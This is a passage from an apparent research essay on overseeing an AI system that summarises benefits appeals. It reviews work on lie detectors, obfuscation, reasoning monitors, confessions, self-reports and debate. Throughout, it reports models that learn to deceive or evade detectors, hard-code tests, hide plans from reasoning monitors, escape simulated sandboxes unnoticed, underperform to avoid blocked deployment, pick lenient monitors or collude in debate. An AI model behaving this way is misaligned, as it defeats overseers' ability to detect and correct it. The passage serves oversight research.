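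People who write for reviewers are under the same pressure, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the pressure on AI systems is stronger. They also warn that an AI system's mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know how to find, that some of its arguments may be too hard for people to follow, and that copies of one model will tend to repeat the same errors.

The evidence for this argument is still thin. In the 2024 programming task, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually look for, and its wrong programs passed more of the evaluators' tests, as the argument predicts. But that experiment has the problems described above. Bowkis and colleagues cite plenty of bad behaviour in recent models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting that it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, but they accept that many such errors are fairly easy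 to catch at present. They propose studying tasks that experts can check easily but lay reviewers cannot, so that researchers could use the experts' verdicts to identify what lay reviewers had missed.

They note that in most fields, later results expose the mistakes reviewers missed. They worry about safety research because a wrong verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A wrong denial of benefits is serious for the claimant, but the agency can reverse it and learn from it if it discovers the mistake.

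### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* proposes collecting feedback only after the evaluator has seen how a decision turned out, which should help if evaluators are easy to mislead about what will happen. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so an AI model simulates them. For example, a simulated customer talks to the assistant, buys a television, and learns whether it has the resolution they wanted before rating the assistant.

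The simulation helps because it does not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant cannot improve its rating by raising false hopes. It doesn't have to be very accurate. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced the large model that ran the simulation with the small assistant model itself.

They measured results by true utility, which is −1 for a purchase that fails the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. With immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18.

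The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who rated the assistant once after deciding what to buy and again after learning how the purchase turned out.

| Trained on | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

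At the time of the decision, people rated the two assistants almost equally. An agency that surveyed its reviewers right after each case would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

The method has a limit that matters a great deal for benefits. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant had wrongly told them that no product met their needs, their second rating could not reflect the error. The researchers also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long-term consequences that unfold in several stages.

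Denied claimants are in much the same position as the people who bought nothing. Suppose the agency eventually discovers every wrong grant, because it reviews the people it pays, but discovers only a share $d$ of wrong denials. If it penalises both errors equally, a system that thinks a claim has a chance $p$ of being valid expects a penalty of $1 - p$ for granting it and $pd$ for denying it. Granting scores better only if

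$$p > \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

If the agency discovers every error, training favours approving any claim that is more than 50% likely to be valid. If it discovers only a tenth of the wrong denials, that threshold rises to about 91%, and training pushes the system to deny claims that are probably valid. Delayed feedback would then have removed a bias towards persuasive summaries but introduced one towards denial.

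Simulation could fill the gap only if the simulator could tell whether a denied claimant had qualified. It would need the full file, because a simulator that relied on the system's summary would miss the letter that the panel missed. The agency could instead follow up a random tenth of denied claimants and count each wrong denial it found as ten, which would bring the threshold back to 50%. Someone would have to trace those claimants a year later and establish what condition they were in when the system denied them.

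## Adding lie detectors and reasoning monitors to review

Tracing claimants takes a year and reading whole files takes hours, so an agency would welcome an automatic check that helped its experts decide where to look. One candidate is a lie detector that estimates whether a model's answer is deceptive from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces the answer. An accurate detector would probably help direct experts' time, but once its flags influence the rewards, training may make the model more honest or may only make the flags rarer. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which of these happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

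### A detector that decides who labels

Cundy and Gleave assume that a developer has a few expensive labellers who recognise lies, and many cheap ones who prefer a lie to the truth unless they know it is a lie. Their scheme, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD), has four steps.

1. Experts label a small share of the answers, 5% in the main experiment, as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a detector on those labels. It is a simple statistical classifier that reads activations from the model's middle layer at the end of the answer.
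3. The detector scores the remaining answers. Those it flags go to the expensive labellers, and the rest go to the cheap ones.
4. The labels train a reward model, and the language model then trains on its scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

Giving ordinary labellers a detector that flags deceptive-looking answers would amount to the same scheme, with the same people in both roles.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each one gives the model some facts and a user's question, and includes one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

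A fixed rule stood in for the labellers. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these values give an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth and a detected lie a 12% chance. If the detector flags a share $d$ of lies, the average lie is worth

$$-d + 2(1 - d) = 2 - 3d$$

This is less than 1, the value of the truth, whenever $d$ is above one third. A detector that flags 80% of lies lowers the average value of a lie to −0.4, so honesty should be clearly the better strategy.

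The detector is most useful when lies are rare. If 5% of answers are lies, and the detector flags 80% of lies and 1% of truthful answers, about 5% of all answers go to the experts. If the experts checked a random 5% instead, a lie would earn an average reward of 1.85, so lying would still be rewarded more than telling the truth. In the experiment, half of the answers were lies, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that random checks would have been enough there because the experts were reviewing so many answers anyway.

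### Why the average detection rate misleads

Cundy and Gleave mostly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the questions before this training. They compared on-policy and off-policy training. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers, here eight per question, and learns from the reward model's scores. In off-policy training, it learns only from the pairs of answers already in the dataset.

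With on-policy training, deception rose above 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%. With off-policy training, it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained models illustrate the difference:

| Training method | Lies the detector flagged during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

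The model trained with a detector that had a 57% detection rate lied almost all the time, even though that rate is well above one third. The one-third threshold would hold if every lie were equally likely to be caught, as in a random audit at a fixed rate, but a detector consistently catches some lies and misses others.

Suppose a model could tell ten different lies in reply to a question, and the detector always flagged the same eight. The average detection rate would be 80% and the average lie would be worth −0.4, but the two lies it always missed would each be worth 2. A model that tries many answers will sometimes produce those two, and training then makes them more common. Eventually they could be the only lies it tells, and the unchanged detector would catch none of them. The 80% rate applied to the lies in the original data, most of which the trained model no longer tells.

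Off-policy training offers less opportunity for this search, because the model gets no scores for its own attempts. It still learns that labellers sometimes prefer lies, which probably explains why deception gradually increased as the detector got worse.

### What kept the models honest

A penalty for drifting away from the original model also made a large difference. In on-policy training, the model maximised

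$$R - \beta D$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this KL regularisation. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, some 90% of answers were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, $\beta$ mattered much less.

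A good detector helps partly because it leaves the reward model few undetected lies to learn from. At a detection rate of 95%, only one lie in 20 in the training data goes undetected, so the reward model may never learn what those lies have in common. A better reward model might learn this, and when Cundy and Gleave used one that learned the exact reward values, it generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. A detector that is adequate now could therefore become inadequate if developers improve their reward models.

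They could also catch more lies by lowering the threshold for a flag, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. In the benefits case, if most of the month's 10,000 summaries were honest, the panel would get about a thousand false alarms.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that larger models were worse at exploiting the gaps. They adjusted the penalty so that every model could move equally far from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model, with one billion parameters, to 14% in the largest. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is high for a detector that supposedly misses one lie in a hundred, and none of this deception would appear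 in the detector's records.

They also tried rejecting flagged answers automatically instead of sending them to experts. This did not significantly increase deception, although results varied widely when the detector was weaker. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary version of the same idea, deception rose again at detection rates above 90%, possibly because penalising truthful answers that were wrongly flagged gave the model extra information about the detector.

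A detector trained on one kind of material did badly on another, and could raise too many false alarms to be practical. If a benefits agency trained its detector on back injury claims, the detector might flag honest summaries of psychiatric claims.

Omissions would be a harder problem for the agency. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts supplied to the model, so their experiment gives no detection rate for a truthful summary that leaves out the specialist's letter. The agency would need labelled examples of omission, which the panel can produce only by reading full files. The main detector was trained on about 3,250 labelled answers, and one trained on 300 was less accurate. At six or seven full files a month, the panel would need almost four years to label 300.

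The agency could create examples faster by having its staff delete letters from summaries. But Cundy and Gleave note that detectors usually transfer only moderately well to new kinds of material, so a detector trained on the staff's deletions might miss the system's.

### The Obfuscation Atlas

In SOLiD, the detector affects only the labels. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) penalised the model directly for triggering a detector, on a coding task where cheating arises naturally. The model writes a short program and can see the test that will score it. It can solve the problem or hard-code the expected result, so that the program passes the test without working in general.

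Training of this kind can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Does the model deceive? | Does the detector flag it? | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No | No | The model solves the problem or admits that it has not |
| Open deception | Yes | Yes | The model accepts the penalty |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | No | The text of its answers |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | No | Its internal states |

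The last two look the same to anyone who sees only that the detector flags nothing. Researchers can tell them apart by running the trained model's answers through the original model. If the detector still flags nothing, the text must have changed. If it flags the answers, the trained model's internal states have changed.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the changes in internal states came from drift, a side effect of reinforcement learning that occurred with or without the detector penalty. The penalty encouraged only the changes in text, which are a form of learned concealment.

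The literature review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* explains that in the usual form of reinforcement learning, the penalty changes only an answer's score, and training makes low-scoring answers less likely. Training does not calculate how the model could produce the same answer with internal states less likely to trigger the detector. "The most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training on the signals that researchers use to look inside a model.

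Drift can still ruin a detector. In one version of the coding task, a penalty on long answers made hard-coding the highest-scoring choice. Before training, detectors built on general examples of lying scored a deceptive answer above an honest one about 99% of the time. After training, they did so only 38–66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models also endorsed hard-coding as acceptable in 45–65% of their responses, up from 10–40%. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as the models changing their opinions about whether hard-coding is honest.

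A new detector trained on examples of hard-coding separated cheating from honest work perfectly, so the information was still there. If the benefits agency's system drifted in a similar way, a detector built in the first year might stop responding to omissions by the third, even if nobody had used that detector in training.

Training produced honest models when the penalties for triggering the detector and for moving away from the original model were both high enough. According to the literature review, this held for all four models in the study. The honest models also passed as many tests as models that had never had an incentive to cheat, so honesty did not reduce their ability. In February, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that strong penalties "can" produce honest models, and they strengthened this to "reliably" in the conference version of *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

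"Reliably" may be too strong for other tasks. Although the penalty doesn't directly instruct the model to change its internal states, it still favours any strategy that happens to suppress them, and longer training gives the model more chances to find one. Cundy and Gleave's on-policy training generated 150,000 answers, so even if a detector missed only one sampled lie in 10,000, the training could have produced about 15 undetected lies. Training runs at leading developers are far larger.

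An experiment by Gupta and Jenner, which the literature review also discusses, gives this worry some support. They explicitly rewarded models for harmful answers that did not trigger a detector. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed the same text, so internal states accounted for part of it. But in that experiment no honest answer could earn a high reward. In the coding task, honest solutions were fairly easy to find, and the review does not establish what would happen on tasks where they are hard to find. In the benefits case, deciding a claim might be such a task when the file does not show whether the claimant qualifies, unless the agency rewards the system for saying that the file is inconclusive.

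Other groups have had good results with imperfect detectors. The review describes work by Prasad and colleagues, who used detectors as rewards to reduce false statements. The trained model was 58% less likely to make them when it ran with the detectors, and the detectors still worked after training. They scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original model, so drift in the trained model could not affect the reward. In a study by ariaw and colleagues, a penalty from a detector with only about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. This detector outperformed an artificial monitor with 90% accuracy, so accuracy alone seems to be a poor guide to how well a detector will work in training.

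### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can read it. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning works better in practical settings than monitoring only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. For the benefits panel, a reasoning monitor could be the quickest way to learn that the system had noticed a letter and left it out.

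Training may remove the advantage. In 2025 Baker and colleagues put a monitor's score into the reward, so that a model lost reward when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that such training can leave the bad behaviour in place and make it less visible in the reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues tried to restore the lost visibility without using a monitor in training. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict than other reasoning about the same question does. It also penalizes the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage private codes. They tested the method on models that researchers had trained to conceal things. One wrote programs that cheated on tests, and another acted as a customer-support assistant and denied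 known product defects.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Answers that deny a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of programs to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of answers to 2%. Most of the improvement in coding came from a change in behaviour, since the share of programs that really worked rose from 11% to 49%. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to test whether the gains persist under more training and attempts at evasion.

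Models are also getting harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing it out. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call both signs imperfect measures, but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

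The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same trend in its tests of new models. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests from 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

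AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

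Models also got better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. A benefits agency could still get useful warnings from the system's reasoning today, but it would be unwise to treat the absence of warnings as evidence that a summary is complete.

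### Training on the detector or holding it back

Cundy and Gleave consider detectors safest in training when they catch more than 90% of lies on the relevant material, the training is off-policy, and a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest original. They also advise developers to keep some monitoring out of training so they can check whether the model has adapted to the detector. All of this relies heavily on work from one organisation, FAR.AI, which produced both SOLiD papers and the *Atlas*.

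A held-back check is useful only if it can still work when the check used in training fails. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* warns that two checks may share blind spots, or that training on one may weaken both. The review therefore considers training on monitors of written reasoning riskier than training on detectors that read activations. If training teaches a model to leave a plan out of its written reasoning, no other monitor of that reasoning will find it. With activations, a developer can hold back detectors built on different data or different layers, and can train new ones afterwards.

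The benefits agency has good reasons to hold its detector back. It cannot show that the detector catches 90% of omissions, and it has few full readings to test it with. As a check, though, even a mediocre detector could save the panel a great deal of time. Suppose 5% of the month's 10,000 summaries omit an important letter, and the detector flags 70% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 350 summaries with an omission and 95 without. The panel would find an omission about once every three months if it chose its six or seven full readings at random, but about five a month if it chose them from the flagged summaries.

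The agency could correct those decisions at once, but it would have to keep the corrections out of the training data. Otherwise it would be running the two-tier scheme, with the detector determining which of the system's summaries get an expert's verdict.

The panel would also have to read some unflagged files, because 150 of the month's 500 omissions would be among them and drift could raise that number. At two a month, the panel would read 24 in a year. If it found no omissions in them, the agency could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 12% of unflagged files had one. The records office's index of specialists' letters would cover every file, and drift in the system's internal states could not affect it.

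## Rewarding disclosure separately from the judgement

The index can show that a letter exists, but the system has read the letter and may be able to assess how much it matters. The agency could therefore ask the system to report what it left out of each summary, and score the summary and the report separately. Admitting an omission would then not lower the summary's score, whereas a single reward for both outputs can penalise the admission.

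In 2016 Christiano considered optimising an answer and its explanation for different objectives, but he had doubts. One difficulty is that reviewers can hardly ignore a damaging explanation when they score the answer, but if they never use the explanation, they will keep rewarding bad answers.

To avoid this, Saunders proposes that the reviewer score each answer before seeing its explanation, but after seeing all earlier explanations. An explanation earns a reward only for information that is new to the reviewer. In the benefits case, the system's first summary to omit a specialist's letter would get the usual 80% approval, and the report revealing the omission would also score well. The panel would then start checking files for letters. If approval of incomplete summaries fell to 50%, the system would do better to mention the letter, which gets 65% approval, and would earn nothing for repeating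 the old admission.

The scheme makes explanations hard to learn, because the system gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. Saunders also expects that a system will be able to use a deceptive strategy before it can explain it, and reviewers could not detect the problem in the meantime. An explanation also helps only if it teaches reviewers about a whole class of answers, which a report that one letter was missing from one file might not do.

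### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a simpler form of separation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows.

1. The model answers a request as usual, and its answer earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, an instruction from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
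3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. That score trains only the confession. It never changes the reward for the answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

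OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, broken instructions and invented facts, which differed from the tasks in its confession training. Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

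*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the research, gives more detail. In 11 of 12 tests, the model admitted at least half of its violations. Across the five tests for hallucination, meaning invented facts, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures leave about 5% of answers unaccounted for. In the rest, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to one in about a fifth of the answers that had none. At that rate, the benefits system would make nearly 2,000 false confessions a month. If each cited a page that a clerk could check in a minute, checking them would take about 33 hours a month, which seems manageable.

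Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions had often been uncertain before training, but afterwards it was much more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction. In one test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment. A benefits system might similarly report that it had left out a letter without mentioning that the letter undermined its decision to deny benefits.

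The researchers call this a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing power. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers but apparently little reason to lie in its confessions. The results therefore show that reporting improved, but not how reliable it would be under strong pressure to conceal.

### Two scores for one appeal

Suppose the panel scores each summary without seeing the report, and a separate grader gives the report a score of 1 if it seems accurate and 0 otherwise.

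| What the system does | Score for the summary | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the letter, reports no omission | 0.65 | 1 |
| Omits the letter, admits it | 0.80 | 1 |
| Omits the letter, denies it | 0.80 | 0 if the grader notices |

Rewarding disclosure separately removes the penalty for admitting an omission. It also gives the system no reason to make mistakes so that it can disclose them, which was a danger with a combined reward. But training still favours leaving the letter out of the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. The claimant benefits only if somebody reads the report and corrects the decision.

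The agency also has to keep the report away from whoever scores the summary. If a doctor reads the admission first and marks the summary down, the reward for the summary will again depend on what the system admits. This might teach the system to mention letters, or it might teach it to write summaries whose omissions it fails to notice when reporting on them.

Even with separate rewards, training the system to report honestly could change how it writes summaries, because the same parameters produce both the reports and the summaries. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter then cannot affect the main model's answers. Later training of the main model could still affect the reporter, since the adapter works on top of the main model's parameters.

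### Can the system fool the grader?

The grader of confessions is also fallible, so a system might learn to mislead it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model, so it earns more reward by cheating. Even if a false confession also has a 50% chance of working, admitting the cheating earns more if the grader can verify the admission more than half the time. A model that has cheated can usually show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every fault.

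They tested this by training a model with the same weak judge grading both its answers and its confessions. The model had to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, became less accurate at spotting violations. The confessions still became more honest, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

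The benefits case has a less convenient structure. Let $v$ be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and $m$ the chance that it catches a false denial. Honesty then earns more on average only if

$$v > 1 - m$$

If the grader accepts 95% of true admissions, it has to catch more than 5% of false denials for admitting an omission to score better than denying it. A grader that reads only summaries catches none, so the system would score best by denying every omission, however easy an admission is to check. The agency would have to give the grader the whole file. An AI grader could at least read all 600 pages, though it might miss the same things the system does.

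The grader could also reward a report that admits minor omissions but not a serious one. For example, a report might admit to omitting two duplicate forms and an invoice but not the specialist's letter, and a grader that had missed the letter would rate the report as complete. The agency could reduce this risk by giving extra credit for the most serious omission that a report correctly identifies. The credit would go only to the report, so the system would gain nothing by creating serious omissions to admit.

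### Faults that the system does not recognise

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lying, but it seriously limits how much confessions can help the benefits panel, because a model can be trained into a habit of omission without recognising that anything is wrong.

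The rule suggested earlier, that summaries must mention every specialist's letter, would help because the system could list the rule in its report and check the summary against the file. Without the rule, the system might treat the letter as one of many details that a one-page summary has to leave out. Barak and colleagues warn that models may answer honestly about the faults they are asked about without revealing faults that nobody thought to ask about. They think a model's written reasoning may be better at revealing these. In many of their tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although some of those tests looked for the influence of a hint or bias, whereas confessions are designed to report wrongdoing.

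Asking the system to describe its general habits may not help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic. The panel would probably learn more from asking "Which letters in this file does the summary not mention?" than from asking whether the system tends to omit evidence. A clerk can check the answer to the first question, and the system can answer it without identifying why it left anything out.

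### Other ways to train self-reports

A model may also learn to confess from simple examples. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it then replied honestly when asked whether its answer was true.

They then gave the trained model longer tasks with secret objectives. In one, it had to book flights for conference guests, choose only American Airlines even though those flights were far more expensive, and keep this confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where there was none. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

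This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that honest reporting can continue under pressure to conceal. However, the secret was an instruction in the model's context, and the model disclosed it whether or not it had followed it. A benefits system that learned from the panel's approval to omit letters would have no such instruction to disclose.

The training can also make a model much less accurate. *Spilling the Beans* trained the model to give wrong answers so that it had something to admit. In *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested a similar version on factual questions that the original model could answer. It got 48% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the original model when retested. Training on the model's own mistakes instead of supplied ones reduced the error rate to 11% but removed much of the benefit. When told to defend a wrong answer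 and conceal the mistake, the version trained on supplied mistakes confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points. These results come from one model and mostly from single training runs, and the researchers could not explain why the two versions differed.

They conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing. The benefits agency could perhaps train a separate copy of its system to answer questions about the working system's files and summaries. The copy might find the missing letter, but it would not necessarily be able to explain why the working system left it out.

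Methods based on adapters can also be inconsistent. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tests whether models with reporting adapters describe behaviours that researchers have planted in them. Across eight settings, one of which had no planted behaviour, the new method succeeded 66% of the time on average and an earlier one 39%. The earlier method succeeded every time on one of two closely related behaviours, switching to French and inserting French, and never on the other. A panel that had tested a model with such an adapter on missing letters could not assume that it would also report missing hospital records.

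*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning when the task does not reward it. A model that already admits failures may therefore stop, so the agency would need to keep rewarding honest reports whenever it retrained the system. Barak and colleagues think this is practical at scale, because their grader does not require advance knowledge of whether an answer broke the rules.

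### When disclosure costs the system its authority

Once the system is in use, there may be no reward for honest reports. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested how often four models report themselves without being trained to do so. They gave the models tools for alerting an AI or human monitor, then set tasks that encouraged them to follow planted hints, use leaked answers or give biased advice. An outside judge, GPT-5, decided which cases should have been reported.

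When reporting was optional, the models reported themselves in about 16% of the cases that deserved a report, on average. When the instructions tied the models' evaluation to using the tools, the number of reports rose to about 147% of the number of deserving cases, but the additional reports were of minor faults. Golchin and Wetter found no self-reports of high-severity misbehaviour, though in at least one case that the judge considered severe, a model reported itself but called the fault minor.

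The models also tended to choose the most lenient monitor. They preferred the AI monitor to a human one, and when they could choose among junior, senior and lead human monitors, they almost never chose the lead. Golchin and Wetter interpret the low reporting rate as unwillingness, because the models are good at using tools. But that skill doesn't ensure that a model recognises its own bias, so some of the failures to report may be due to ignorance. The results give the benefits agency a good reason not to let the system decide who reads its reports or how serious an omission is.

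Suppose the agency has trained its system to report honestly, and the panel uses the reports to decide how much authority the system should have. Two versions each omit an important letter from 500 of the month's 10,000 summaries. Version A admits 450 of these omissions and version B admits 50. If the panel reacts to the number of admissions, it will send all of A's denials to caseworkers and let B keep deciding appeals. The agency will then have selected the version that conceals more, even though it rewarded disclosure separately from the judgement in training, and the vendor will learn that candid systems lose contracts.

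A system that had learned to report as a fixed habit might continue even when honesty cost it authority. One that took later consequences into account might not. If the agency imposes a cost $f$ for an admitted omission and a larger cost $F$ for one that it discovers, and discovers a share $d$ of hidden omissions, admitting is better only if

$$f < dF$$

With seven random full readings a month, $d$ is about 0.07%, so $F$ would have to be more than 1,400 times $f$. If a detector helped the panel find five of the month's 500 omissions, as in the earlier example, $F$ would only have to be more than 100 times $f$.

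The agency could set $f$ to zero and use admissions only to correct individual decisions, but this would be irresponsible if 450 omissions a month showed that the system was unfit to decide appeals. It would be better to compare the two versions by the omissions that remain after the panel has acted on the reports, which number 50 for A and 450 for B. This would reward the right version, though slowly, because in a year of about 80 random full readings the panel would expect to find only three or four undisclosed omissions from B and probably none from A.

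### When silence is bad news

Economists have argued that disclosure may not need a special reward. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal even unfavourable information if buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose sellers offer goods of quality 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20, all equally common. A seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but cannot lie about it. If everyone stays silent, buyers expect the average, 60, so sellers at 100 and 80 gain by disclosing. The average among silent sellers then drops to 40, so sellers at 60 gain by disclosing too. The average drops again to 30, and sellers at 40 follow. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only sellers at 20 with nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers can infer their quality from their silence.

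The argument depends on sellers being able to verify their statements at little cost, and on buyers knowing that every seller has information to disclose. If buyers thought there was a 50% chance that a seller did not know the quality, silence would be weaker evidence of low quality. If the sellers rated 40 and 20 stayed silent along with all the uninformed ones, buyers would expect silent sellers' goods to have an average quality of about 51. Neither seller would gain by disclosing, so the unravelling would stop.

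The benefits panel is closer to this second case. Most files behind the system's denials contain no contrary letter, so a summary that mentions none usually hides nothing, and the panel would be wrong to assume that a letter was left out. In the market, unravelling starts when the seller with the best goods proves their quality, but a system with a complete summary cannot prove that nothing is missing. Training would also push the system to disclose only if doctors consistently gave lower marks to summaries that mention no contrary letter.

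The records office's index could restore both conditions for specialists' letters. If the index listed no letter, the panel could accept a summary that mentioned none. If it listed a letter that the summary left out, the panel could treat the omission as bad news, and the system would do better to disclose any letter that hurt its case less than the panel would otherwise assume. But no office keeps an index of the patterns a system has learned from thousands of appeals. If the system had found that claims with a certain combination of symptoms usually turn out to be valid, the panel would not know that this information existed and would have no reason to infer anything from its absence.

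## Using opposing AI systems to expose omissions

A second AI system that had processed the same appeals might have found the same pattern, and the agency could reward it for telling the panel. This is the idea behind debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model.

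1. The system that handled the appeal defends its denial, and a second system with the same file argues for a grant.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said or left out.
3. The panel reads the exchange and picks a side.
4. The winner earns a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and training makes winning arguments more likely.

The two systems' rewards add up to zero, so anything that damages one side's case helps the other. If the summary leaves out the specialist's letter, the second system can win by quoting the letter and giving the page number, and a doctor can check the quotation in a minute.

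The threat of exposure can also change the summary. The earlier example put approval at 65% with the letter mentioned, 80% with it left out and 50% with the omission exposed. If the opponent finds the letter with probability $d$, leaving it out earns an average approval of

$$0.80(1 - d) + 0.50d = 0.80 - 0.30d$$

This is below 0.65 when $d$ is above 0.5. The panel alone cannot come close to that rate, but an AI opponent could read every file.

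The letter will stay hidden if the hospital never sent it, because neither system will have it. It may also stay hidden if both systems benefit from not mentioning it. For example, two copies of one model might learn to cooperate if the agency also rewarded them for keeping debates short. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

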